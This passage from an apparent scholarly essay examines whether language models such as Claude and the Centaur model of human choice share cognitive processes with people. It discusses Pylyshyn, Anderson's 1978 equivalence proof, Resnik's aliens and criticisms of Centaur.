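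Without such tests, a theorist could adjust both the algorithm and the architecture until the model fitted any results. The psychologist John Anderson argued in 1978 that researchers could never use behaviour to choose between two models that predict the same behaviour. Pylyshyn answers that this is true of every science, since one could in principle devise laws that fit every observation so far and still imply that the earth is flat. Scientists choose the theory that explains the most with the fewest adjustable parts, and they can also use some behaviour, such as response times, as evidence about the steps behind the answers.

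He adds that those response times must follow from the steps the model takes to reach its answer. A program could instead calculate how long a person would take and print that prediction with its answer, but nobody would call it a model of the person's thinking, however accurate its predictions were.

Language models do badly on a simple version of his first test. People slow down at words that are hard to predict, but for a passage of a given length, a model's forward pass goes through the same layers and performs the same number of operations however hard the next word is to predict. Researchers looking for a shared process therefore have to find something else in the model that varies with difficulty. Hu, Lepori and Franke examined one candidate, how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer.

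### A middle grade of equivalence

Richardson and colleagues agree with Pylyshyn that matching outputs is not enough, but they don't think AI should aim for his standard, which they call "hard" equivalence. They propose a standard between the two. They think intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. Two systems meet the middle standard to the extent that they share seven features of this activity. The last column of the table shows how they rate nine kinds of AI system, from the prompting methods of 2022 to "AI scientists" that propose and rank hypotheses. A system "displays" a feature if its output suggests the feature but the system lacks it.

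| Feature | What a solver does | Nine kinds of AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Makes many attempts and improves on the failures | All do it, though reasoning models only on hard tasks |
| Temporal extension | Comes back to the work later and builds on earlier attempts | All only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Notices when a problem is badly posed and doesn't settle too early | All only display it |
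| Feedback with the medium | Lets the proof, canvas or data change the course of the work | Seven do it |
| Value-laden framing | Judges which problems and moves are worth pursuing | Only AI scientists display it |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answers to other people's objections | Four display it |
| Formative dimension | Becomes a different kind of practitioner through practice | Three display it |

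Richardson and colleagues propose measuring the features with "process audits" that work the same way for people and machines. An auditor might pose a problem that lacks the information needed for a single answer and see whether the solver notices. The auditor might also add new information halfway through, dispute a solution, or bring back a related problem weeks later with any stored notes removed. Some evidence suggests that such measures detect differences that scores miss. They cite a study by Rmus and others that gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and advanced AI agents. Measures of how the participants worked could distinguish the two groups even on tasks where they performed equally well.

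Even if two systems shared all seven features, most of what Pylyshyn wanted to know would remain open. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in a swarm of honeybees choosing a nest site, and in slime mould, a single cell that builds efficient networks by reinforcing some paths and withdrawing from others. Scout bees advertise sites by dancing and send signals that stop others from recruiting for rival sites, which is nothing like what a mathematician does when looking for a proof. If the bees and the mathematician both follow one process, that process is a very general pattern of work, and knowing it does not explain how either of them gets from one state to the next.

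The scheme does not apply to adding 36 and 59. Neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor a practised adult makes failed attempts at the sum, reconsiders what the problem is or responds to critics, so an audit would have almost nothing to score in either case. It would also miss that the adult carries a 1 while the model combines an estimate of the total with the last digit.

Scoring from behaviour also has the same problem as Claude's explanation. An audit relies on what people say while they think aloud and on the record of steps a machine takes, and a record can include steps that played no part in the answer. Inserting new information helps, because a solver that carries on unchanged was probably not using the step in question. But two solvers could both respond sensibly while using different algorithms. The seven features seem more useful for describing how a system handles long, open-ended work than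 for showing that it shares a process with people.

### Resnik's aliens

The same disagreement comes up in an exchange in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. Futrell and Mahowald first proposed their model systems in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which appeared there with critical commentaries and a reply.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, objects to the word "model". He says a model needs parts and relationships that correspond to those in the real thing. Biologists have evidence of this correspondence when they choose animals for medical research. They prefer mice for studying tumours because mice share cancer-related gene pathways with people, and ferrets for influenza because their lungs work like ours. Nobody has comparable evidence about language models. This is a fair point about medicine, but researchers can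 learn from a species before they understand its mechanisms. Geneticists bred fruit flies for decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Resnik then imagines two aliens, Abbot and Costello, who evolved separately from us for billions of years. Within a year of landing, they absorb nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and invite scientists to study their "brain-boxes". He sees no reason to expect what happens in the boxes to correspond to what happens in human heads. He thinks many people reach the opposite conclusion about language models through an "argument from amazingness", in which a system that does something so human so well must also work in a human way.

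A more careful version of that conclusion rests on the contravariance principle, which holds that hard tasks have few solutions and that those solutions are alike. Resnik offers two counterexamples, the different ways sharks and dolphins hunt and the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. An iterative program keeps the last two numbers and adds them, which takes 8 additions to reach the tenth number. A simple recursive program works out the ninth and eighth numbers separately, each from scratch, and repeats this down to the first two numbers, which takes 54 additions. For the twentieth number, the counts are 18 and 6,764. The two programs always give the same answer, but Pylyshyn's test of how the number of steps grows would tell them apart.

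The Fibonacci example is only weak evidence against the principle, because computing the sequence is easy. The sharks and dolphins are a better case, because catching prey is hard. They also rely on different senses, much as a language model learns from text alone and a child learns from sounds, sights and other people.

Resnik's other reason for doubt is that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Separate subproblems multiply the possible solutions. Five subproblems that could each be solved in two ways would allow 32 combinations, so two good systems could easily end up with different ones. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overemphasised the division into sound, grammar, meaning and use, and cite evidence that people process these together. They also point to recent work that finds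 unexpected similarities between the transformer design and theories of the working memory people use to understand sentences.

Futrell and Mahowald like the story of the aliens and think it describes the present situation well. But, as with the sharks and dolphins, they find it hard to imagine that studying such brains would teach us nothing about our own. That seems right, and Resnik can accept it, since he recommends language models as tools, but he denies that the aliens' way of handling language can stand in for ours. Futrell and Mahowald concede that convergence may not happen even if it is possible, so linguists would still need evidence about people before they could say whether people handle language the same way.

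### Predicting difficulty and explaining it

Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, make a similar complaint about the study of reading. In the 1960s, psychologists tried to predict how hard a sentence is from the number of grammatical operations (transformations) that linguists needed to derive it. Under this theory, a passive question, for instance, should be harder than a plain statement. The theory failed often enough to become a standard warning to students, although some of its findings about which sentences are harder have lasted.

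Nair and Phillips see the same aim in surprisal theory, which holds that a word takes longer to read the less probable it is in its context. Language models supply the probabilities, and the predictions hold up across many languages and large collections of text. But in a language model, the effect of context comes entirely from computing probabilities, which may not be true of people. A reader might read "nurse" quickly because the sentence made it likely, or only because "doctor" appeared earlier and the two words are associated. A model's probabilities mix these two influences. They also account poorly for how people respond to sentences that swap who did what to whom, and to sentences that seem grammatical at first but are not.

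Futrell and Mahowald suggested that weak statistical models held psycholinguistics back before the current generation of language models. Nair and Phillips reply that the field advanced through tightly controlled experiments, often with small models that researchers could understand. They would like to see more models built on predictive coding, a theory in which each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and passes on mainly the errors. Ohams and colleagues' 2026 predictive coding model of reading predicts ordinary reading data about as well as language models of similar size. Because the two kinds of model work so differently, their similar fit can't show which one resembles a reader. Nair and Phillips prefer the predictive coding model because its measures refer to specific steps in processing and its operations are biologically plausible.

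*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) extends the complaint to researchers who say they work only at Marr's computational level. Researchers often choose a language model because its surprisal fits human reading best. This already selects one algorithm over others, so they should at least find out what the model's internal transformations compute before using it to explain how people process language.

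### Comparing the steps themselves

In 2024, Tosato and colleagues collected several proposals for comparing processes. Researchers could look for the circuits in a model that handle a particular grammatical or semantic property. Work of this kind later revealed the two routes Claude uses to add numbers. Researchers could also change the input systematically and follow the effects through the model's layers, while neuroscientists did the same with people. A more speculative idea was to treat the pattern of a model's weights as a description of its process and relate it to the connections between brain areas.

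The most direct proposal was to interfere with both the brain and the model. Neurologists have long studied how injuries and electrical stimulation affect language, and researchers can delete or alter parts of a model in much the same way. Tosato and colleagues say that similar effects from comparable interference would suggest that the algorithms are equivalent.

That conclusion depends on what the researchers interfere with. The school method and Claude's method both use the last digits, so losing them would produce similar mistakes in both. Interfering with a step that only one method has, such as carrying, is more informative because it tells the two apart. A person who forgot to carry would answer 85, but Claude would be unaffected because it doesn't carry. If Claude lost its estimate of the answer's size, it would have only the last digit, 5.

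### What the comparison needs to know about people

Comparing processes requires knowing the human process, and usually nobody does. An adult adding 36 and 59 may round 59 up to 60, add 36 and take away 1, rather than carry as schools teach, so carrying may be the wrong method to compare with Claude's. People's own reports are not a reliable guide. Pylyshyn warns that people who describe their thinking aloud leave out steps and sometimes invent a rationale afterwards, much as Claude gives a mistaken account of its own arithmetic. He also describes research that needed a large number of very detailed rules to explain children's seemingly random mistakes in subtraction, which is among the simplest mental processes.

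Buller thinks that the usual evidence can't settle such questions by itself. He argues that processing times, verbal reports and the relative difficulty of tasks can help to choose between two computational models only if each kind of state in the models corresponds to a particular kind of brain state. Response times, for example, measure how long a physical process took. They indicate the number of mental steps only if the brain carries out steps of the same kind in a similar way each time. Buller concludes that psychologists have to study the steps of thinking together with the brain processes that carry them out. Anyone comparing people with language models would then need to understand the brain much better, however well they understood the model.

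Researchers also disagree about how finely to describe a process. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon faced this problem when they modelled how people solve puzzles. If the steps are too large, the real problem-solving may happen inside a single step. If they are too small, each choice looks arbitrary because the description has broken up the plan that explains it. Pylyshyn's tests can show that a step needs to be broken down further, but not that the breakdown is complete, and he admits that his two tests might pick out different levels.

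Whether two processes are the same can depend on the level of description. Claude's method could be the same as that of a person who thinks "a bit over 90, ending in 5" if it is described as "estimate the size, find the last digit, combine them", but not if it is described as weights multiplying activations. Pylyshyn expected evidence to narrow the choice over time. In 1984 he thought it foolhardy to lay down final conditions, since many of the methods he relied on had been unavailable or not understood 25 years earlier.

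## The case for predicting behaviour first

Comparing processes requires a detailed account of human thinking, which psychologists usually lack. Researchers who start with behaviour hope that a model that predicts people's choices across many tasks will help them find such an account. Their main example is Centaur, the fine-tuned language model that Richardson and colleagues rate as at most weakly equivalent to human cognition.

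In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues point out that most of psychology's models cover only one kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices but not how they learn, plan or explore. In 1990 Allen Newell urged psychologists to build unified theories instead. Binz and colleagues think a computer model that can predict and simulate behaviour in any domain is an important step towards such a theory.

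### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote the experiments by hand as plain text, and each document contains the instructions and everything one participant saw and did, in order. Many of the experiments are "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines without knowing how well each one pays. A line in one of these documents might record that the participant pressed L and got 84 points.

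Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these documents. They left its 70 billion weights unchanged and added a small number of new ones. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a table of weights W, the same layer of Centaur computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are two narrow tables of new weights and α controls how much they count. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million weights. The new tables are only 8 numbers wide, so L₁ and L₂ would contain 64,000 weights each. Across the whole model, the new weights amount to 0.15% of the old ones. The training program counted errors only on the participants' responses, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how experimenters word instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics chip.

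### Tests on new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it by the average surprisal of the participants' choices, so lower is better. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, then repeated the comparison on experiments that were not in Psych-101.

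| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For new participants, these scores mean that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It beat them in every experiment but one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each person separately, but here each specialised model used the same settings for everyone, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in the prompt.

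The test with a new story used the two-step task, in which a first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice. The task distinguishes people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever earned a reward last time. Psych-101 includes a version about spaceships, and the test used one about magic carpets. The three-option test was a bandit task. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model did badly on this test, since guessing at random among three options would score 1.10. Binz and colleagues had set its parameters on a two-option task, so the result mostly reflects how poorly it transfers. No specialised model could be fitted for logical reasoning, because Psych-101 had no similar experiment. Centaur also predicted people's choices in six other kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas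 and economic games.

In all these tests, Centaur read a person's real choices up to that point and predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also ran simulations in which Centaur saw only its own earlier choices. They used the horizon task, a two-option bandit task in which participants know how many choices they have left. People try the less familiar option more often when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12, against 52.78 for people, and explored about as much as they did. In simulations of the two-step task, Centaur planned ahead in some runs, repeated choices that had been rewarded in others, and mixed the two in the rest. People vary in the same way.

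### Response times and brain activity

Centaur's response times can't usefully be compared with people's, because it performs the same computation whether a choice is easy or hard. Binz and colleagues instead used Hick's law, under which people respond more slowly when the response is more uncertain. They measured uncertainty as entropy, the average surprisal over the possible responses. The entropy is 0.69 if Centaur gives two options 50% each, and 0.33 if it gives them 90% and 10%.

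A statistical model fitted to nearly four million response times explained 87% of the variation when it used Centaur's entropies, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'. These figures include variation that the statistical model attributes to differences between groups in the data, typically fast and slow participants, so entropy alone explains less. Pylyshyn would not have accepted this as a model of thinking, because the predicted times do not follow from the steps Centaur takes.

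Binz and colleagues used a linear mapping to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task from each model's activations. Centaur's activations predicted the scans better than Llama's at every layer they compared, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second set of scans, five people read 1,000 short sentences. Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher on average, and the difference was not statistically significant at any single layer. Binz and colleagues ran this test mainly to check that fine-tuning had not damaged Llama's existing match to brain activity.

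Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that the first result shows only that Centaur contains slightly more information about the task than Llama does. Any system that does the task well has to keep track of the same options and rewards as a participant, so its internal states will correlate with the participant's brain activity no matter how it makes its choices.

### From predictions to readable theories

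Binz and colleagues call Centaur a "foundation model of human cognition" because of its breadth. After Newell proposed unified theories of cognition, researchers suggested testing them in a "cognitive decathlon" of ten experiments. They were responding to earlier researchers' fear that established fields would greet a unified model with an "attack of the killer bees". Binz and colleagues say Centaur has won the equivalent of 16 decathlons. According to Orr and colleagues, the 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition. The published article is more cautious and leaves the unified theory as the next step.

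Binz and colleagues used scientific regret minimization to show how prediction can lead to theory. This method identifies choices that a highly predictive model gets right and a readable theory gets wrong, because the theory should be able to explain those choices but doesn't yet. They applied it to an experiment in which people saw whether four experts had approved or rejected each of two products, then judged which product was better. When an expert approved only one of the two, that product was the better one 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert.

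They first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain what participants were doing. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more approvals and follow the best expert if there is a tie. This rule fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. Its AIC, a measure of misfit that also penalises adjustable parameters, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

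The choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed had something in common. People had chosen the product with fewer approvals when a better expert favoured it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts. Suppose that the best expert approves only product A and the two worst approve only product B. Counting approvals gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2. The other part gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A scores 1 and B scores 0.375. If σ is the weight on this second part, the combined scores are

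A = 1, B = 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ),

and people should favour A when σ is above about 0.62. The new formula had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and it is short enough to read. It also changed the conclusion of the original comparison, which had favoured a strategy of weighting every expert by accuracy.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, automated this procedure. Their program finds the choices that Centaur predicts clearly better than the current formula and gives them to a language model, Qwen3-32B, which rewrites the formula. After five rounds, the formulas had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best reached 71.73. Both demonstrations used the same experiment, so they are limited evidence that the method works in general. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) nevertheless describes the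 method as a way to use models like Centaur to develop more accurate explanatory models.

The best argument for starting with prediction is probably that researchers can test the new formula directly on people's choices, so its value doesn't depend on whether Centaur works as people do. Centaur could still mislead them about what the theory is missing. If it predicted some choices only because people tend to press the same key twice, researchers could think the theory was missing something about how people weigh the experts, when it had only left out that habit.

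### Criticisms of the predictions

Several critics have tested whether Centaur uses the instructions. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialised models. But Centaur could have inferred the task from the rest of the prompt, so Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made larger changes to the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They deleted the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an instruction to always answer J in another, and kept only the list of keys that the participant had pressed in a third.

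Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it was given only the key presses. Its predictions were significantly worse in every altered condition than with the full prompt, so it uses some of the missing information. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses.

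Centaur's failure to follow the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence against it than it looks. Centaur was trained to predict what participants did, and the rest of the prompt showed them pressing other keys too, so ignoring the instruction was the best way to predict them. The result with only the key presses is harder to dismiss. On two tasks, Centaur predicted people better from their key presses alone than theories of the task did with all the information, which counts against the theories as much as against Centaur.

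These tests give a reason to doubt Centaur's predictions whenever a change in the instructions would change what people do, though they don't undermine its accuracy on ordinary prompts. Richardson and colleagues cite a study of moral judgement in which small changes of wording altered the task's meaning for people but not for the model, and the model's judgements no longer matched theirs. In the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof but had not refuted the wider programme. Centaur's creators had not responded to Live Science's questions when it published the article.

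#### When Centaur has to act by itself

Namazova and colleagues accept that a simulator doesn't have to explain anything. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and biologists find it very useful. But a simulator has to produce realistic behaviour, which is harder than predicting one choice at a time. Suppose somebody makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches only once. A rule that always predicts a repeat would be right 98 times out of 99, but a simulated participant who followed it would never switch.

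The test used two machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time and swapped payout rates after 50 trials. People usually change machines several trials after such a swap. Centaur's simulated participants adapted only weakly, and some didn't adapt at all. The original Llama behaved more like a standard learning model than Centaur did, even though Centaur had predicted that model's choices better one at a time. The data for this test came from the learning model rather than from people.

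Namazova and colleagues used human data for the horizon task and found that Centaur failed to reproduce the effect of having more choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration on the same task in the original article. They measured total reward and estimated how much each participant explored, while Namazova and colleagues tracked the share of good choices from trial to trial. This difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement, but a model that explores as people do should show the effect that the task was designed to measure.

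The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. Centaur's training did not include it. A specialised model predicted and simulated people better than Centaur did, and Centaur more often kept using an old rule or abandoned a correct one. These results count against Binz and colleagues' proposal to use Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people.

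Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also report behaviour that no person would show, especially under absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* mentions differences between Centaur and people in short-term memory and reaction times. In a *Science* news story, O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. The complaint about speed need not contradict the 87% figure, which Binz and colleagues obtained by estimating response times from Centaur's uncertainty. Centaur can also write a response time as part of its answer, because some Psych-101 documents include response times as text.

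#### Measuring how people and models choose

Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, who helped create Centaur, later worked on the study of thirty tasks that Richardson and colleagues cite. That study, *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), compared 97 people with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers recorded, for example, how often a participant repeated a choice after winning or kept to a rule that no longer worked.

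People and agents scored about equally well on 13 tasks. Given one person and one agent, a program using only their scores on those tasks would pick out the agent about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With their patterns of choice, it would do so 88% of the time.

Centaur can only read text, so Rmus and colleagues tested it on three tasks, including card sorting. On average, its patterns differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three agents. A program trained to recognise people classified Centaur as human in 44% of runs, and the other agents in at most 20%. Learning from millions of human choices therefore seems to make a model's patterns more humanlike, as well as its final scores. Training models directly on the patterns reduced the gap to 0.22. On tasks outside that training, however, the gap was 0.66, slightly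 larger than the 0.62 for models that had only learned to copy individual choices.

Rmus and colleagues call these patterns process measures, but the patterns are still behaviour, recorded over a series of choices. They can rule out some accounts of how a system chooses, but they don't show the system's internal steps.

### Criticisms of the explanation

Some objections would remain even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly. Bowers and colleagues argue that successful prediction would not be an explanation. Orr and colleagues, who make the argument in more detail, welcome Psych-101 and the large collaboration behind it, but think Centaur leads towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition" because it proposes no mechanism for human thought.

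Orr and colleagues compare Centaur with ACT-R and Soar, two long-running attempts at a unified theory. Such theories rule out some behaviour in advance. No serious theory allows memories of events to become easier to retrieve as time passes, or people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could probably learn to predict both if the training data contained them. Orr and colleagues also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur's predictions had been poor. The fault could have been in the data, the fine-tuning, the transformer design or any of the weights. No idea about the mind would have been refuted, so they conclude that Centaur "isn't even wrong".

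This is a good objection to treating Centaur as a theory, but Binz and colleagues mostly don't treat it as one. Binz, Rmus and colleagues accept that highly predictive models offer "limited insight" into mechanisms, and they use Centaur to improve theories that people can read and refute. Orr and colleagues would prefer to develop it for practical forecasting, for instance in disaster response or medicine, without making any claims about cognition.

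Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike performance, which they call the ascription fallacy. They propose a score for how plausible a system is as a model of the mind:

P = 0.5S + 0.25G + 0.25M.

S reflects how many of the mechanisms in established cognitive theories a system has, G how wide a range of abilities it covers, and M how closely it matches people's accuracy, errors and timing. A system with none of the mechanisms and the maximum score on everything else would score about 0.5. Researchers who put prediction first could object to the weights, which Da Pelo and colleagues vary as a check. They could also object to the choice of mechanisms, which depends on the theories one already accepts.

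Da Pelo and colleagues also gave the two-step task to five other language models, which had no training on Psych-101 but could look up how the task works. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, with no statistically significant difference. But the comparison used only 300 human decisions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The estimates of each model's probabilities are also rough, because the researchers made them by repeating every question 150 times at a setting that nearly always produces the model's top answer. If the result holds up, it weakens the case for fine-tuning on this task but supports the idea that language models can predict people.

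In *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) deny that Centaur is general at all. They imagine a demon, named after Pylyshyn, that can compare the exact procedures used in any two experiments. People try to win points in a bandit task and to remember in a memory task, but in both tasks Centaur reads the beginning of a story about a participant and predicts the next word. The demon would find that Centaur uses the same procedure in all 12,720 possible pairs of its 160 experiments. They think Centaur's success at finishing these stories is worth celebrating but isn't a step towards a unified theory.

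Reading about an experiment does differ from taking part in one. In a go/no-go task, for example, people have to press a key for one colour and hold back for another, whereas Centaur has no key press to hold back. In an earlier paper, Orr and colleagues suggested having people complete the same transcripts as Centaur to see whether they respond as they do in the real experiment.

The claim that Centaur always follows one procedure is less convincing, because it depends on how much detail one uses to describe the procedure. A network with fixed weights can still use different internal computations for different problems. Binz and colleagues want to examine Centaur's activations next, which could show whether it handles bandit tasks and memory tasks in the same way. They hope to turn the findings into hypotheses about people.

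## Can behaviour reveal the process that produced it?

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what the mind holds when people imagine something, such as a letter or a chessboard. Some thought it holds something like a picture, with its parts laid out in space. Others thought it holds a list of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, in the same format it uses for what people read. Each side had experiments that seemed to support it. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could never settle the question, because either kind of theory can match the other's predictions.

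### Anderson's proof

Anderson divides what a person does into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns that representation into another one. Decoding, D, turns the result into a response R. With a single transformation,

R = D(T(E(S))).

Now take a second theory with a different kind of representation, and suppose that a function f pairs every representation in the first theory with exactly one in the second. If the first theory uses pictures and the second uses propositions, f turns a picture into a complete description of it, and the inverse function f⁻¹ turns the description back into the picture. Give the second theory these processes:

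E* = f∘E, T* = f∘T∘f⁻¹, D* = D∘f⁻¹.

The circle means "after", so T* turns the description into a picture, transforms the picture as the first theory would, and describes the result. Running the three processes in order gives

D*(T*(E*(S))) = D(f⁻¹(f(T(f⁻¹(f(E(S))))))).

Each f⁻¹ undoes the f applied just before it, which leaves D(T(E(S))), so the two systems give the same response to every stimulus. The same is true of a longer chain of transformations, because the f⁻¹ at the start of each later T* undoes the f at the end of the previous one.

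The proof works only if the second representation keeps every distinction that the first one makes. A system that recorded a letter's name but not its tilt could not copy one that recorded both. The functions f and f⁻¹ must also be computable, since otherwise the second theory would include steps that no machine could carry out. Anderson shows that one can always construct these functions if both encoding processes are primitive recursive, which roughly means that one can calculate in advance a limit on how much computation they need. He finds it hard to imagine that the brain computes anything more demanding.

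Matching people's reaction times requires a further assumption about speed. The two systems' total times match if each step of one takes as long as the matching step of the other, but T* adds a translation before and after T. If the first system takes 30 milliseconds to perform T and the second needs 5 milliseconds for each translation, the second must perform T itself in 20 milliseconds. Anderson assumes that it can. He admits that better knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but nobody had such knowledge in 1978.

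The proof shows only that at least one copy exists. A system that kept translating its propositions into pictures would hardly be a rival to the picture theory, but there may be a simpler T* that never uses a picture, and Anderson gives an example.

### Two ways to turn a letter

In a 1973 experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In such experiments, people take longer the further the object has to turn. A natural explanation is that they rotate a mental picture until it is upright.

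Anderson's picture model stores the letter as a grid, with a 1 for each filled square and a 0 for each empty one. T rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. D then compares the result with a stored grid of the normal letter and bases the response on how well they match.

The other model stores the letter R as a list of propositions about six lines and the points where they end. Some propositions give the length of a line or the angle between two lines, and one states that one of the lines is a half-circle. Another five give the directions from the middle of the upright stroke to the other points. The first column of numbers below comes from Anderson's list, and the other two follow from it by arithmetic. All are in degrees, measured anticlockwise from a line pointing right.

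| Point | Upright R | R tilted 60° anticlockwise | Upright mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the upright stroke | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Right end of the top bar | 63 | 123 | 117 |
| Right end of the middle bar | 0 | 60 | 180 |
| Bottom of the upright stroke | 270 | 330 | 270 |
| Foot of the leg | 315 | 15 | 225 |

Turning the letter changes only these five numbers. If each step is 10 degrees, the tilted R takes six steps in both models. Both predict that reaction time rises steadily with the tilt. After the turning, the propositional model compares the five directions with those of a normal R. If the letter is a mirror image, three of the five don't match.

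The reaction times suggest a process that works in small steps, which could operate on either a picture or a number. Anderson argues that changing a number slowly is no more arbitrary than rotating a picture slowly. That seems right, since neither has to be done in small steps. One could subtract 60 from an angle at once, and a computer can redraw a grid at its final angle without going through the angles in between.

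The claim that people think in pictures therefore predicts nothing until somebody specifies how people use the pictures. Researchers can only test a representation together with a process, as in Yetman's example of two walkers with identical maps. Claims about processes have a similar problem. Anderson notes that two different transformations can produce the same behaviour if the encoding and decoding around them also differ, so researchers who compare processes instead of representations still have to specify the rest of the system.

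### What the proof leaves open

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies he lists is the belief that an invertible function like f connects the states of rival theories. This is a good objection to applying the theorem to all rival theories, because if two theories keep different information, no such function exists and experiments may be able to distinguish them. But Anderson himself states that the theorem requires such a function, and one seems to exist for his two models of the letter R.

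Another fallacy on the list is that propositional models deserve as much credit as image models because they can account for the same data. Anderson argues that any extra credit for predicting a result, rather than adjusting a theory to fit it afterwards, belongs to the representation and process together, because the prediction depended on assumptions about the process. He also thinks every current theory is wrong somewhere and will need adjusting. Researchers should abandon a theory when a rival explains the data much more simply, which can happen after too many adjustments.

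Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls claims of this kind "inherently boring" but argues against them anyway. He separates what a theory claims from how anyone could test it. In his view, people either mentally rotate something like a picture or they don't, even if nobody has yet thought of an experiment that would show which. Anderson compares equivalent models of the mind to the wave and particle models of light, where physicists can use whichever suits the calculation. Pylyshyn uses a different comparison from physics. Physicists can write the laws of mechanics in Newton's form or Hamilton's because the notation is not part of their claim. In a theory of the mind, the notation can be part of the claim, because the theory may propose that the system stores certain symbols and applies rules to them.

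Pylyshyn is right that there can be a fact about which process produced a behaviour, but that doesn't give us a way to find it. His preference for theories whose reaction times follow from their steps is more useful in practice. It is a reason to reject a copy that matches people's reaction times only because its author made it run faster, but not to reject the model with the five angles, whose times follow from its steps as directly as the picture model's do.

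Anderson still thought psychologists could make progress. Most models differ in their predictions, and an experiment that refutes one model also refutes all its equivalents. If people judged letters equally fast at every tilt, both of the models above would be wrong. He thought no model in 1978 accounted for all the existing results on imagery, so finding even one would be a considerable achievement. By his reasoning, even a version of Centaur that predicted every choice perfectly would be only one of many systems that could do so.

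Anderson also looked for criteria other than behaviour. Simplicity favours a single propositional code, because one set of laws could then cover everything people remember. If experiments kept finding different laws for pictures and for words, this advantage would disappear. Efficiency favours several codes. INTERLISP, a programming language of the time, had separate formats for lists, grids and strings of text, because forcing everything into lists made programs slow. By analogy, the mind might have three codes. Anderson thought such arguments might one day show how many codes there are, but probably not what kind they are.

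Physiology could in principle settle the matter, but the evidence available in 1978 was indirect. For example, the right half of the brain seemed better at spatial tasks, but that could be because it stores pictures or because it has procedures for spatial tasks that work on propositions.

### Using more than the answers

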